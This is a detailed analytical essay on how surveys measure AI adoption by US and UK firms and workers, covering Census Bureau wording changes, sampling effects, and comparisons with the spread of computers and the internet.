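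Allen's growth figures imply that about 9.6% of firms were using AI under the old wording in September 2025. The first survey under the new wording gave 17.3%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the national figures. Nearly all of the difference comes from the change in the questionnaire, so joining the two series would make adoption appear to grow by 80% in about two months, which would look like strong evidence for the economy-wide version.

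Multiplying the older figures by 1.8 wouldn't repair the series, because the proportional increase varied by industry. The new wording raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, in manufacturing and by 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services, which implies earlier rates of about 4.7% and 22.6%. A plausible reason is that documents are a law firm's product, so a lawyer who drafted them with AI could already answer "yes" under the old wording. A factory whose accountants used a chatbot probably answered "no", because accounting isn't part of making its goods.

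Ramp's article supports the change even though it breaks the series. It argues that back offices do a huge share of American work and that AI is already changing their tasks, so a survey that ignores them undercounts adoption. It also mentions a Census economist who opposed the change because the bureau could no longer track growth since 2023.

Both have a point, and which matters more depends on what one wants to know. The new question measures breadth better because it includes the departments where a firm is most likely to begin, which the old one left out. The old question came closer to measuring integration, because a firm that uses AI to make what it sells has usually gone further than one that drafts emails with it. But neither question measures whether a firm has reorganised anything. The bureau has asked about that separately, in a supplement that ran from November 2025 to February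 2026 and covered 15 business functions, training and changes to workflows.

### The chart that showed large firms retreating

In September 2025, two months before the survey's wording changed, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data by firm size that caused some alarm. Each point was an average of six surveys. Among firms with 250 or more employees, AI use peaked at around 14% in July and fell to about 12% by the end of the summer.

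Journalists took the dip seriously. Tech.co's *US Census Bureau* called it the first significant and consistent decline since the technology became popular. Gizmodo cited it alongside an MIT study of failed corporate pilot projects and suggested that AI might be a "trendy bauble". In November, The Economist estimated that the employment-weighted rate had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and concluded that demand looked "surprisingly flimsy".

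These readings were reasonable, and chance is a poor explanation for the fall. Firms with 250 or more employees supplied about 2.2% of responses in late 2025, or about 440 per survey. At a rate of 13%, the standard error for a sample of that size is about 1.6 points, so a two-point change between two single surveys would be weak evidence of a real change. Averaging six surveys reduces the error to roughly 0.7 points, before any allowance for the survey's weights. A two-point fall is large relative to that error, although measuring from the highest point of a series guarantees that later values will be lower.

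A change in the survey sample is a better explanation for the dip. On July 14, 2025, the bureau began collecting data from a new sample. Over the summer, each new survey in the six-survey average replaced one sent to the previous year's firms, so the chart was comparing different sets of large companies during the apparent decline. This doesn't prove that the new sample caused the dip, but it is a reason not to conclude from a few surveys that adoption among large companies was falling.

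Another problem with The Economist's later reading was that its figures, due on October 9, were not released until November 20 because of a federal government shutdown. The bureau collected no data for another six weeks. By the time the figures came out, the bureau had already begun asking the new question.

Later data make a lasting retreat very unlikely. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, redrew the chart with figures up to October 2026. Under the new wording, about 30% of the largest firms reported using AI in February 2026 and 40.7% in October. The jump from 12% under the old wording to 30% can't be read as growth, because the question changed in between. The ten-point rise after February is much better evidence, because firms answered the same question both times. Large firms may still have cut back for a while on using AI to produce goods and services,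 but the bureau no longer asks about that in its core survey, so the old series can't be extended to check.

### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Since October 19, the Census Bureau has asked businesses in its survey whether they used Super Intelligence, "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI", with examples such as "generative SI" for marketing and "virtual SI agents" for customer service.

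The question still legally covers the same things, but the person filling in the form doesn't have the statute at hand. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that "superintelligence" usually means something much stronger, close to its meaning in "AI 2027". A manager who knows that meaning and skips the explanation could honestly deny using any superintelligence.

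After the change, 13.9% of businesses answered "do not know", according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), up from the 10% to 11% that Allen found at the end of 2025. The article adds that no one has established a link between the increase and the new name. The examples in the question have also changed since November 2025, and their effect would be difficult to separate from that of the name.

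After a summer of steady growth, the share of firms reporting use barely moved when the name changed. Kent Applied gives 24.6% for the last survey under the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0%. Because consecutive surveys go to different panels, each panel is better compared with its own result twelve weeks earlier. In the panel the bureau contacted on October 19, the share rose from 21.8% to 24.2%, or 2.4 points. In the next panel, it rose from 22.4% to 25.0%, or 2.6 points. Between November 2025 and July 2026, while the wording stayed the same, the twelve-week rise was never more than 2.4 points. On this comparison, the new name did not visibly slow growth in reported use.

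The October 19 change may still have hidden some growth. Suppose that about three more firms in every hundred now answer "do not know". If they use AI about as often as other firms, the change has lowered the "yes" share by less than one percentage point. If they all use AI, it has lowered the share by about three points. Either effect is small compared with that of the 2025 rewording, but anyone claiming that adoption slowed or sped up in the autumn of 2026 should mark October 19 as a break in the data and wait for more surveys.

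### Which measure answers which question

A claim about firms needs a count of firms, and a claim about workers needs a count of workers. This sounds too obvious to state, yet most misuse of the 18%, 41% and 78% comes from ignoring it. The following choices suit the questions that matter between the two views:

| Question | Measure to use | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| What share of US firms use AI at all? | Census Bureau rate, with each firm counting once | Stay within one wording |
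| What share of workers have an employer that uses AI? | An employment-weighted rate | Name the survey: the Census and executive figures differ by more than 40 points |
| What share of workers use generative AI themselves? | Real-Time Population Survey | State whether use means ever, weekly or daily |
| How much of all work involves AI? | Workers' reports of hours and frequency | Don't infer it from the share of users |
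| Are firms willing to pay for AI? | Ramp's payment data | Covers one company's customers, and unused subscriptions count |
| Have firms built AI into their work? | Questions about functions, training and changed workflows | No headline adoption rate measures this |
| What do people do with a particular product? | That provider's usage records | Don't extend them to other products or to non-users |
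| Does AI speed up research at AI companies? | Measurements inside those companies, such as coding uplift | National surveys can't detect it |

McKinsey's survey is not in the table because each question above has a better source. It is still useful for comparing what its respondents report about different business functions or results, because the makeup of the sample distorts those comparisons less than it distorts a headline adoption rate.

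The safest evidence of a change over time comes from one measure with unchanged wording, over a period long enough that a new sample or an odd quarter can't account for the result. The evidence is stronger when measures with different faults agree. From December 2025 to September 2026, Ramp's index rose from 46.6% to 55.9%, while the Census rate rose from about 18% to about 24%. The levels are far apart and shouldn't be averaged. But the growth in breadth that both recorded is probably real, because unused subscriptions can raise only Ramp's figure and managers' ideas of what counts as AI can raise only the Census figure.

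## Measuring how fast individuals took up generative AI

Americans aged 18 to 64 answer the same questions every quarter in the Real-Time Population Survey, so it gives the clearest picture of how fast individuals took up generative AI. In the series that Bick and colleagues publish from the survey, the share who use generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, a gain of about 2.5 percentage points a quarter. Use at work grew more slowly, from 33.3% to 45.2% of employed adults over the same period, or 1.7 points a quarter (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*).

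In a newer wave, from August 2026, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts overall use at 60.8% and use at work at 40.5%, and neither figure continues its earlier trend.

| Quarter | Any use, adults 18–64 | Use for work, employed adults 18–64 |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
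| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% |

### Steady growth, then a fall at work

Up to the spring of 2026, quarterly gains in overall use ranged from 1.4 to 3.9 points, with a standard deviation of about one point. Sampling error alone would produce about that much variation, given around 5,000 usable responses per wave. As far as this survey can show, people took up generative AI at a steady pace, and no quarter stands out as one when a better model brought in many new users. This isn't evidence against the pace-first view, because companies released better models throughout the period, and a steady stream of improvements could produce steady growth.

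The fall in work use is less likely to be noise. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) dates the 45.2% figure to May, so the rate dropped 4.7 points in three months. With about 3,500 employed respondents per wave, the standard error of such a change is about 1.2 points, or somewhat more after allowing for the survey's weights. Summer holidays probably don't explain the drop either, because work use rose between the spring and August of 2025. That leaves a real decline or a change in who answered the survey, which draws on an online panel. Overall use fell by only one point, so if the decline in work use is real, most of the people who stopped using generative AI for their jobs still use it outside work.

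Until there are more survey waves, the measured growth rate of work use depends heavily on the dates chosen. It is 1.7 points a quarter from August 2024 to May 2026, but 2.4 if we start from the dip in November 2024, and only 0.9 from August 2024 to August 2026. The year-over-year increase was ten points in May 2026 and three points in August.

The economists have also revised their 2024 figures upward. The first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put overall use in August 2024 at 39.4%, the source of Narayanan and Kapoor's 40%, and work use at 28.0%. The current series gives 44.6% and 33.3% for the same quarter. Comparing the old 40% with the new 61.8% therefore overstates growth by about five points.

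### Where other American surveys agree and disagree

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. About half used chatbots. The sample includes people aged 65 and over, roughly three-quarters of whom never use a chatbot. If people in that age group make up 23% of adults, the rate among younger adults is about 57%. The Real-Time Population Survey, which excludes people aged 65 and over, recorded almost the same rate that quarter, 57.9%.

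Pew also found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. The earlier survey asked whether people had *ever* used ChatGPT, which also counts those who tried it once and gave up, so the change in wording probably didn't exaggerate the growth. Asking whether people have ever used any generative AI gives a much higher figure. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026), which describes a study by a trade association of technology companies, reports 75% for November 2026, up from 45% two years earlier. Such a figure can hardly fall, because it still counts people who have stopped using generative AI.

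Estimates of use at work vary more. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce as daily adoption hits record* (2026). The share rose by about 2.7 percentage points a quarter. But the 50% includes anyone who used AI at any time during a year, as Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* explains, and only 28% used it at least a few times a week. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports the highest rate, about 55%, from a Census Bureau household survey. The bureau asked the question in March 2026, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026).

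| Survey | Date | Workers who use it | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau household survey | March 2026 | About 55% | AI on the job |
| Gallup | February 2026 | 50% | AI in one's role, however rarely |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Q1 2026 | 43% | Generative AI for one's job |
| Pew | February 2026 | 38% | Chatbots for tasks at work |

The rates fall as the definition narrows from AI to generative AI to chatbots, which probably explains much of the spread. Asking workers whether some of their work is done with AI gives a lower rate still. Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* reports that 21% of workers in September 2025 said at least some of their work was done with AI. A month earlier, the Real-Time Population Survey found 37% using generative AI for their jobs. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to polish an email could truthfully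 report using generative AI for their job without saying that some of their work is done with AI.

One survey shows use of generative AI at work falling while others show it rising, and question wording can't explain the difference. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 American workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026, using the exact wording of the Real-Time Population Survey's question about work. The percentage using generative AI at work rose sharply in early 2025, levelled off in the mid-to-high 30s and declined late in the year, while the Real-Time Population Survey's rate kept rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares the surveys and describes them as diverging, with Gallup's rate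 also still rising.

The difference more likely comes from the samples. Hartley and his coauthors used a different panel company, included workers over 65 and weighted their results by age, education and race. Bick and his coauthors also weight by occupation, which matters because managers and programmers use generative AI far more than most workers do. If a panel gradually included fewer of them, weights that ignore occupation would correct for only part of the change, and adoption would seem to fall. Nobody has shown that this happened.

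Hartley and colleagues think the decline fits with a plateau in public interest, citing falling Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini". Searches alone are weak evidence, since regular users open the app without searching for it. But their result looks less isolated after the August 2026 wave, because work use has now fallen in both surveys, though in different quarters.

Daily use is the least settled figure. About a quarter of adults used chatbots daily in Pew's February survey. But in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, Edelman reports that 8% used AI at least six days a week in March and 19% did in August, based on polls by Epoch AI and the research company Ipsos. Adults' habits can't have changed that much between February and March, so the gap must come from differences in the questions or the samples. The rise from March to August is more believable because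 it comes from a single series. It suggests that existing users were turning to AI more often while the number of users was growing little or not at all.

### How many people are left to start

Most adults who don't use chatbots have no plans to start. In Pew's survey, 5% of them thought it highly likely that they would use one within a year, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. Non-users are about half of all adults, so if everyone in both groups started, the adoption rate would rise by about ten points in a year. The Real-Time Population Survey measured the same pace of adoption up to May 2026. If only the "highly likely" group started, the rate would rise by two to three points.

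Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third gave not knowing how. This suggests that price and equipment explain little of their non-use. Pew's data don't show whether a more capable product would interest them. A pace-first writer could argue that it would, and a diffusion-first writer that people who see no use for a chatbot won't want a better one.

### Counting ChatGPT and Gemini users

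Company figures cover the whole world and show faster growth. ChatGPT grew from 110 million users in January 2024 to 500 million in April 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). In October 2026, the trade publication PPC Land reported that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

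Over the 15 months to April 2025, ChatGPT's user base grew 4.5-fold, adding 390 million people. Over the next 17 months it grew 2.4-fold, adding 700 million. A writer can therefore accurately report either that growth slowed, in percentage terms, or that it sped up, in users added per month.

Adding the ChatGPT and Gemini counts would be a mistake, because many people use both and a monthly count includes people a weekly count leaves out. The counts also don't measure how much each product matters to its users. Paying is a better sign of that. By Epoch AI's figures, the paying share of ChatGPT users fell from about 5.5% in January 2024 to 4% in April 2025. The number of subscribers more than tripled, but free users grew faster.

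### South Korea and other countries

South Korea was probably some months ahead of the United States in using generative AI for work. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers aged 15 to 64 in May and June 2025 and found that 51.8% used generative AI for work. The American rate that quarter was 35.1%. Comparing these two rates exaggerates South Korea's lead, because the Korean rate includes everyone who had ever used it for work, while the American rate counts only current users. The share who had used it for work in the previous week was 37.4% in the Korean survey and 35% in the United States in November 2025.

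Hartley and his coauthors ran comparable surveys abroad in 2025 and found that fewer than 25% of workers in Italy, Canada and Japan used generative AI at work, compared with about 40% or more in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia. People in all these countries could use much the same chatbots at much the same prices, so differences this large must come from something other than the models, such as language, the mix of jobs or employers' attitudes.

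### The comparison with the computer and the internet

The claim that generative AI spread faster than earlier technologies rests mainly on *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. For this paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming adapted questions from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly labour force survey. In October 1984, that survey asked workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" They replaced "a computer" with "Generative AI" and dropped "directly", as the government did from 2001. They then counted the years since each technology's first mass-market product.

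For computers they chose the IBM PC, released in August 1981, the first computer to sell more than a million units. For the internet they chose April 1995, when the National Science Foundation retired its network and commercial traffic was no longer restricted. For generative AI they chose the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They say they based these dates partly on ChatGPT's answers about when each technology's first mass-market product appeared.

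The internet had reached 20% of Americans after two years, half the rate for generative AI at the same age. In the working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, generative AI's lead over computers came almost entirely from use outside work, where the rates were 34% for generative AI and 5% for computers. At work they were nearly equal, at 27% and 25%. The version published in *Management Science* in 2026 raises the estimate of overall use in late 2024 to 45% and describes adoption at work as faster than that of the PC, instead of as fast. The computer data are forty years old and haven't changed, so the stronger wording presumably reflects the higher AI figures.

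The method favours the older technologies in some ways and AI in others. The 1984 question covered any computer, including mainframe terminals, which some office workers were using well before 1981. Part of the 25% therefore predates the IBM PC, which makes PC adoption look faster than it was. The early internet figures cover people of all ages, while the AI figures stop at age 64. This makes internet adoption look slower, because older people tend to adopt late.

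### Changing the starting date

The paper acknowledges that computer adoption could be counted from 1977, when the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 went on sale. Epoch AI also considers an earlier start for AI, the 2020 release of GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. The table below applies both alternatives to use at work. It divides the 25% figure for computers in 1984 and the 32% figure for generative AI in late 2024, an average of the two quarterly figures, by the number of years since each chosen start.

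| Start for computers | Start for generative AI | Computers, points per year | Generative AI, points per year | How many times as fast AI was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 2022 | 8.3 | 16 | 1.9 |
| 1977 | 2022 | 3.6 | 16 | 4.5 |
| 1981 | 2020 | 8.3 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 1977 | 2020 | 3.6 | 8 | 2.2 |

Depending on the start dates chosen, the same adoption data put generative AI's spread at work anywhere from no faster than the computer's to four and a half times as fast. If we use the working paper's 27% instead of 32%, computers spread slightly faster when 1981 is paired with 2020. The extreme results come from pairing an early, specialist product with a mass-market one. GPT-3 (2020) was a tool for developers, much as the machines of 1977 were largely for enthusiasts, while the IBM PC (1981) and ChatGPT (2022) each took their technology to a mass market. Pairing 1977 with 2020, or 1981 with 2022,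 makes generative AI about twice as fast.

We can also avoid relying on a starting date by measuring how fast each technology grew once it was already common. According to Harvard University, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that computers took. ChatGPT was about three and a half years old in May 2026, so computers would have reached that level roughly ten and a half years after the IBM PC, in early 1992. That means they gained 19 points in a little over seven years after October 1984, or about 2.6 points a year. Generative AI gained 6.8 points a year between August 2024 and May 2026, but only 3.6 a year if we extend the period to the latest survey wave, in August 2026. It therefore grew about 2.6 times as fast as computers over the shorter period and 1.4 times as fast over the longer one.

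The evidence that generative AI spread faster than the internet is stronger. The internet took about seven years to reach 60% of Americans, while generative AI took three and a half years, or five and a half counting from GPT-3.

### Price and the devices people already had

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that early PCs were expensive. That is probably why the gap outside work is so wide, and no plausible starting date would close it. The gap was much smaller at work, where the employer paid for the computer. The internet was also expensive to adopt in 1995, when a family needed a modem and a subscription as well as a computer.

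Price also affects how to interpret an adoption rate. An employer who bought a PC in 1984 must have expected it to be worth thousands of dollars, while someone who opens a free chatbot need only expect it to be worth a few minutes. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* similarly points out that equal adoption rates at work don't imply equal benefits. If anything, 25% of workers using a costly machine is stronger evidence of value than 32% using a free tool.

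Existing networks and devices have been speeding up adoption for a century. Epoch AI fitted a trend to a set of household technologies and found that the time to reach 70% of US households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. If the trend is extended to 2022, a new technology would take about ten and a half years to reach 30%. ChatGPT had 30% of Americans using it every week after about two and a half years. But most of the technologies in the trend were appliances that people had to buy, and a free website would probably spread faster than the trend even if it were not very important.

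### From fast adoption to economic change

According to the introduction to a 2024 Harvard Gazette interview with Deming, how quickly the public adopts a technology is widely thought to predict its economic impact. The first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* cites studies in which countries that adopted technologies sooner and more intensively also had higher economic growth. Because these studies compare countries, they suggest that a country gains from adopting a given technology early, but they give no reason to think that technologies that spread faster change the economy more.

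Technologies that spread faster don't always change the economy more. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, but it changed the economy far more than the appliances that later spread faster. According to Epoch AI, the mobile game Pokémon Go and Threads, a social network from the owner of Instagram, may have reached 100 million users even sooner than ChatGPT, but neither has changed the economy much. A technology can also matter without having many users, as the laboratory version of the pace-first view illustrates.

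Early evidence on generative AI itself supports the same conclusion. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official labour market records. Most employers in the occupations most exposed to AI had adopted chatbot initiatives, yet the paper found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. In South Korea, Suh and Oh found almost no correlation between the time workers saved and the change in their output. These results show that wide adoption can come before economic change, but not how long the delay will last.

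The best reply is that low cost and easy access are also reasons to expect the later stages to go faster. Bick, Blandin and Deming accept that low costs may speed up diffusion. A company that bought PCs in 1984 had to buy new ones to get better hardware, while chatbot users get a better model over the connection they already have. According to Epoch AI, developers who pay for Anthropic's models through the service OpenRouter move nearly all their use to the newest model within two months. Cheap access also lets employees learn what a tool is good for before their employer decides whether to adopt it. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, remembers that frustrated office workers in the early 2010s signed up for Box on their own and then brought it into their companies.

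This is a good argument where the cost of getting the tool slowed firms down, as it did with PCs and even more with electric motors. It is weaker for the obstacles that remain, such as checking the output, settling who is liable for mistakes and changing how departments work together, since a free chatbot makes none of these easier. Adoption at work may also have always depended on employers more than Levie's story suggests. In August 2024, 27% of American workers had an employer that encouraged them to use generative AI, and 83% of them used it, compared with 7% of everyone else. About four in five of those who used it at work had therefore been encouraged to by their employer. Some employers were no doubt encouraging what their staff already did, but if encouragement caused even half of that difference, the speed of adoption at work depended on managers from early on.

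## Measuring how far firms have built AI into their work

Encouraging staff to use a chatbot takes an employer little effort. Building AI into the work is harder, because someone has to decide which functions it will serve, who will check its output and which old steps can be dropped. A firm can put off those decisions for years while its employees use chatbots every day. Surveys measure integration only indirectly, for example through the number of functions that use AI or managers' ratings of how much AI matters.

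### Growth since 2023

According to the chart that Willison redrew, between 3% and 5% of US firms in every size class used AI to produce goods or services in late 2023, shortly after the Census Bureau began asking. The rate for all firms was therefore about 4%, and it had risen to about 9.6% by September 2025. The Bureau then broadened the wording of its question, and the rate under the new wording rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

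Both series grew by roughly 50 or 60% a year, so recent growth is fast but not clearly faster than before. The newer series rose by more percentage points a quarter, about 2.1 compared with 0.7 in the older one, but it is based on a broader question and started from a much higher level.

Most of the rise under the new wording came in the second half of the period. The U.S. Census Bureau put the rate at 19.8% in early May, and it rose almost five points over the next five months. Small firms must account for most of that gain, because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms. Even a 20-point jump among the rest would have raised the overall rate by only one point. Between December and May, the bureau found no statistically significant change in use among firms with fewer than 20 employees, while use at larger firms was already growing.

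Large firms still lead by a wide margin. Willison's chart averages the six surveys up to October 4, 2026:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The very smallest firms are slightly more likely to report using AI than those with 5 to 19 employees. A plausible reason is that in a firm of three people, the owner's use of a chatbot counts as the firm's use, and whoever fills in the form knows about it. A "yes" is also more informative for such a firm, because one user is a third of the workforce, whereas a company with 2,000 employees can answer "yes" when only a single department uses AI.

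### What firms said they would do

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within the next six months. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 22% said they did, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues. The actual rate was 19.8% in early May and 21.8% in late July, so firms' expectations were about right, if a little early. Use then exceeded expectations, with 25% of firms reporting that they used AI by early November, although the expected rate never went above 23% in the surveys from December to May.

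These forecasts are easier to make than they look, since most firms that expect to use AI already use it. The 22% forecast amounted to a rise of about four points. Firms were also cautious in every industry for which the bureau gives figures. In May, for example, about 14% of retailers used AI and about 17% expected to use it within six months.

British firms' plans were a much worse guide to later adoption. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned 3,500 telephone interviews, which took place in early 2025. Its *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that 16% of businesses used AI at the time and another 5% planned to. If all the firms with plans, and no others, had adopted AI, the rate would have reached 21%. A year later it was 32%, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. If the two samples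 represent the same kinds of business, at least 11% of businesses adopted AI without having planned to in early 2025.

One reason may be that most firms don't think about AI for long before they start using it. Of the British businesses that already used AI in early 2025, 71% had considered it for about a year before adopting it. So many of the businesses that adopted it by early 2026 may not have started considering it at the time of the first survey.

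This counts against treating managers' current plans as the limit on adoption, though the surprise was only in how many firms used AI. A firm can start using a chatbot without a plan, but it is hard to see how an insurer could reorganise its claims department without one.

### Functions and tasks inside American firms

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses data from the Census Bureau's supplement on 15 business functions. About 117,000 businesses responded, so sampling error hardly affects the national figures, though the low response rate could still bias them.

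The paper covers three layers of adoption: whether a firm uses AI in any business function, which functions use it, and which tasks workers do with it. It found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, between 50% and 60% did.

The percentages for functions cover only the firms that use AI, which makes them look much larger than they would as shares of all firms:

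| Use of AI | Share of firms that use AI | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | 52% | 9% |
| Strategy and business development | 45% | 8% |
| Information technology | 41% | 7% |
| Three or fewer functions | 57% | 10% |
| Four or more functions | At most 43% | At most 8% |

A newspaper could accurately report that half of the firms using AI use it for marketing, or that nine in ten American firms don't use AI for marketing. The second is more useful for judging how far AI has changed the economy.

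The number of functions in which a firm uses AI measures breadth within the firm and only hints at integration. Three functions out of fifteen may be most of the office work at a small firm, and most firms are small. A plumber with four employees doesn't have fifteen functions. The count can also make use look deeper than it is, because a firm that wrote one advertisement with a chatbot would count sales and marketing as a function that uses AI.

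The ranking of business functions by AI use is better evidence. Bonney and colleagues find AI use least common in distribution, production and sourcing, where manufacturers and retailers do most of what their customers pay for. The three functions where it is most common consist largely of writing, analysis and coding, which existing chatbots can do without the firm changing its equipment or suppliers.

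The pattern is the same for tasks. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% report using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help and 47% for analysing documents. Most firms (65%) limit its use to three tasks or fewer.

### Workers and firms that adopt separately

Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. In at least 5% of firms, then, workers used AI although the firm reported not using it in a business function.

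The true share must be higher, because some firms use AI in a function although none of their workers use it for their tasks. A shop's software might set prices automatically, for example, while its staff never use a chatbot. If 3% of firms are like this, only 15% have both kinds of use, and the share with worker use alone rises from 5% to 8%.

Even firms' figures for worker use probably miss a lot of it. Weighting firms by their number of workers raises the 23% to 41%. But in November 2025, 41% of all workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at the firms reporting AI use was a user and hardly anyone elsewhere was. More likely, some managers don't know that their staff use it.

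This is evidence both for and against the diffusion-first view. A firm whose manager is unaware of the chatbots has presumably not changed its procedures to suit them. But if workers start using them without waiting for the firm, managers' caution won't hold back individual use for long.

Of the firms that use AI, 66% use it only to augment tasks, which means that a person still does the task with AI's help. At most 34% of AI-using firms, or about 6% of all firms, had AI take over a task or create a new one. Of the firms that handed over tasks, 71% handed over only a small number. Asking whether firms hand tasks over to AI comes closer to measuring integration than counting functions does, because handing over a task changes who does the work.

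Firms that use AI in more functions and tasks, and invest more in it, also tend to report better commercial performance. AI may improve performance, but firms that are already doing well can also more easily afford to experiment with it.

### British firms use AI more but rarely depend on it

The second British survey consisted of 3,503 telephone interviews between January 7 and April 21, 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI had doubled in a year, a rise of 16 percentage points, which is too large to be due to chance with samples of this size.

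| Position on AI, share of all businesses | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it | 16% | 32% |
| Plans to use it | 5% | 6% |
| No current plans | 29% | 24% |
| Considers it irrelevant to the organisation | 51% | 38% |

The group that considered AI irrelevant shrank the most. The planning group barely grew, though a diffusion-first writer might have expected that businesses leaving the first group would plan to use AI before they used it. Businesses either pass through the planning stage quickly or skip it.

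The doubling may overstate how fast adoption grew, because the first telephone survey may have come out low. In a separate survey by the ONS, the UK's official statistics office, use among businesses with 10 or more employees rose steadily from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. If it rose in a straight line, it would have been about 25% in March 2025 and 33% in March 2026, an increase of about a third in a year. The 2026 estimate is close to the telephone survey's figure, but the 2025 estimate is higher.

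Ingham reports that only 14% of "businesses" in the 2026 survey considered AI tools to be of high or critical importance to their operations. That could mean all businesses or only those that use AI. If it means all businesses, and only users rate AI as important, then about 44% of users do so, which would suggest that many firms already depend on it. If it means businesses that use AI, then only 4 or 5% of all businesses rate it that highly.

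The narrower base is much more likely, because the government's report covers the importance of AI tools at the start of its chapter on AI's impact, and the survey's first wave asked businesses that were using AI about its impact. The ONS found something similar in June 2026, when it first asked businesses how extensively they used AI. Among businesses with 10 or more employees, only 10% of AI users said "extensively", which is 3.5% of all businesses of that size.

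Firms can use AI often even if it isn't important to their work, as they might a spell checker. In the 2025 survey, 53% of the businesses that used AI said they used it constantly, although on average only 30% of their staff used it. The kinds of use also changed little as the number of users grew. Among businesses that used AI or planned to, the share naming marketing was 72% in 2025 and 71% in 2026, and the share naming IT went from 64% to 66%. Administration rose more, from 72% to 81%. Because these figures include plans, they can't be compared directly with the American ones.

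### When an average hides deeper use

The ONS describes British adoption as "relatively shallow", partly because the average number of AI technologies used by firms that use AI rose only from about 1.4 in late 2023 to about 1.6 in June 2026. Large language models were the most common kind, used by 18% of businesses, followed by tools for creating images and video, used by 16%.

The rise in this average may understate how much early adopters have expanded their use of AI, because most of the firms in it are new to AI. Suppose that the 12% of businesses that used AI in 2023 still do, and that the other 23% joined later and use an average of 1.4 technologies, as the first group did at the start. The early adopters must then use about two each for the overall average to be 1.6. Their use would have grown by over 40%, while the average for all users rose by 14%.

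The same problem affects any average taken over a fast-growing group of users. Each year's beginners pull the average down, so it can stay almost flat even while firms are learning at a good pace. A survey that followed the same firms from year to year would avoid this. Counting technologies also misses how much a firm uses each one. A firm that moves all its customer service to one language model counts as using a single technology, as does a firm that occasionally drafts an email with it.

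### More firms pay, and existing customers use more

Ramp's payment index had reached 55.9% by September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that adoption among Ramp's customers grew fastest at medium-sized and large companies, and that differences between industries were much bigger than those between size classes. The article also notes that the index doesn't measure how intensively a firm uses what it pays for.

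OpenAI's records do measure how intensively organisations use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and contractors, covers organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version companies buy and manage for their employees, between January 2024 and March 2026. It counts output tokens, the units of text, often parts of words, that a language model generates.

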